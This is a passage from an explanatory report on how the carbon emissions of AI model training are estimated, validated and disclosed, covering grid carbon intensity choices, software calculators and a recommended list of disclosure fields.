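To fill the gaps, the researchers estimated the number of arithmetic operations in a training run from the model's size and the amount of text, converted that to energy using the chips' speed and power, and adjusted for PUE, restarts and delays. About half of the repositories gave so little information that the researchers had to estimate from the number of parameters or the average for similar models.

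For the carbon intensity, they used the region or factor on the model card if there was one. Otherwise they inferred the country from the developer's computing infrastructure or institution and used Ember's national average, as republished by Our World in Data. When they could not identify a country, they used a world average of 445 g/kWh.

This method could give a very wrong figure for a single model. If a Swiss university rented American servers for the example run, the Swiss average would give 420 tonnes, Ember's 2025 US average 4,608, and the world average 5,340. Errors like these partly cancel out over thousands of models, and the team's 40% uncertainty depends on this because it uses the square-root rule.

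However, the choice of grid data source shifts all the estimates for a country in the same direction. The study assigns 23,000 tonnes to the United States and 20,000 to China. Using eGRID's US average of 341 g/kWh instead of Ember's 384 would reduce the American total by about 2,600 tonnes.

To test the method, the researchers compared their estimates with the 292 published totals. About 74% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the published figure and 82% within a factor of three, with a median error of 32%. They estimated 8,176 tonnes for Llama 3.1 405B, close to Meta's 8,930, but only 1,010 tonnes for Llama 3 70B, where the published figure was 1,900.

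The test is less demanding than it looks, partly because the researchers first removed 46 published figures as unreliable and trimmed the most extreme errors. Some removals were clearly right. One model's developers had reported 5,380 tonnes, almost ten times GPT-3's total, for about 1% of GPT-3's arithmetic, and another entry listed 0.04 g, equivalent to one second of GPU work. However, many of the remaining figures are themselves estimates from rated power or software calculators. The estimate for BLOOM, 25 tonnes, matches the published 24.7 because both leave out idle servers and manufacturing. Such agreement shows that two estimates used similar assumptions, which may be wrong.

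The total is also a lower bound for AI as a whole, because it leaves out closed models, failed runs and experiments. The outside estimate for GPT-4 alone equals a quarter of the total. The growth rate may be more informative. Yearly emissions from these models rose from about 450 tonnes in 2020–2021 to more than 40,000 in 2024–2025. Models trained from scratch, including base models, caused 56,000 of the 60,000 tonnes, and fine-tuned versions of existing models caused the rest.

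### What software calculators assume

Researchers who publish a footprint often get it from a calculator. These calculators differ in how they determine energy use, and most fall back on a yearly average for carbon intensity.

| Tool | Source of the energy figure | Carbon intensity by default |
|---|---|---|
| ML CO2 Impact | hours entered by the user × power of the chip | fixed value for the chosen cloud region, or 432 g/kWh (an average of rich countries in 2014) for private machines |
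| CodeCarbon | sensors read during the run | average for the country or, in North America, the state or province, or 475 g/kWh if the location is unknown |
| CarbonTracker | sensors read early in the run, then extrapolated | local value where live data are available, otherwise a yearly average |
| Google Cloud's dashboard | Google's own records | hourly grid average for location-based figures |

With each tool's fallback value, the example run's 12,000 MWh would come to 5,184 tonnes in ML CO2 Impact and 5,700 in CodeCarbon. CodeCarbon can also use live data from Electricity Maps if the user supplies an access key.

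Patterson and colleagues compared two online calculators with measured results for the models they studied. ML CO2 Impact's estimates ranged from 0.53 to 1.64 times the measured values and were 8% too low on average. Green Algorithms' estimates ranged from 0.91 to 2.42 times the measured values and were 48% too high on average. Its estimates also varied with the version and settings. The Green Algorithms paper put Meena at 164 tonnes and the calculator later gave 85, while the measured figure was 96. These tests date from April 2021, and the tools have changed since.

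Users may not notice which factor a tool has applied. *TREB* (2024), a paper on filling gaps in data tables, reports a CarbonTracker result based on 541 g/kWh, which the tool gave as the 2021 average for Shanghai. The same footprint uses 50 g/kWh, less than a tenth of that, for the researchers' laptop. The energy figure is even more doubtful, because using 6.17 kWh in 50 seconds would require 444 kW, enough to run more than 50 of the example run's servers.

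Kim and colleagues conclude that calculators based on specifications are useful for rough estimates, and that meters give the most reliable energy figures. But a better energy reading doesn't make the carbon intensity figure more accurate. A CodeCarbon user with accurate sensors still gets a yearly national average for carbon intensity unless they change the setting.

### What others need to recalculate a footprint

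When developers publish enough detail about a model's footprint, other researchers can use it to estimate the emissions of a different model. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) estimates the emissions of T0, a model based on T5, without measuring energy use. The team started with T5's published 46.7 tonnes and multiplied by 25%, because they had processed a quarter as much text on the same type of chip. Google listed 540 g/kWh for T5's data centre and 410 for T0's, so the team also multiplied by 410 ÷ 540. This gave 8.9 tonnes, compared with 11.7 without the grid correction.

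A single figure in tonnes would not have allowed this. Luccioni and colleagues recommend that developers publish energy, carbon intensity and PUE separately, and Kim and colleagues add the sources and time resolution of each value. Combined with the errors described in earlier sections, their advice leads to this list:

- **Energy**, in MWh, with the point of measurement (chip, server or building), and whether it comes from a meter or from rated power.
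- **PUE**, with the period it covers, and whether the energy figure already includes it.
- **Hardware and hours**: the type and number of chips and the total chip-hours, so that others can check the energy.
- **Start and end dates**, including any long interruptions.
- **Location**, at least down to the balancing authority or grid zone.
- **The emission factor**: its value, publisher, region and year, whether it is an average or marginal figure, and whether it includes imports, fuel supply and gases other than CO2.
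- **Location-based and market-based totals**, listed separately, with the contracts or certificates behind the second.
- **Boundaries**: separate figures for the final run, for development and failed runs, and for manufacturing.

The energy, dates and location matter most, because with those three anyone can replace the developer's emissions factor with a better one. The example run's entry could be as short as "12,000 MWh at the building's meter (PUE 1.2), 1,250 hours from 3 March, northern Virginia." A developer who doesn't want to name the site could publish the grid zone instead.

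Almost no current disclosure meets this standard. BLOOM's developers came close by publishing the training run's site, energy use, carbon intensity and length. Others could therefore recalculate its footprint at 21.7, 57 or 429 g/kWh and see that the reported 433 MWh left out part of the electricity.
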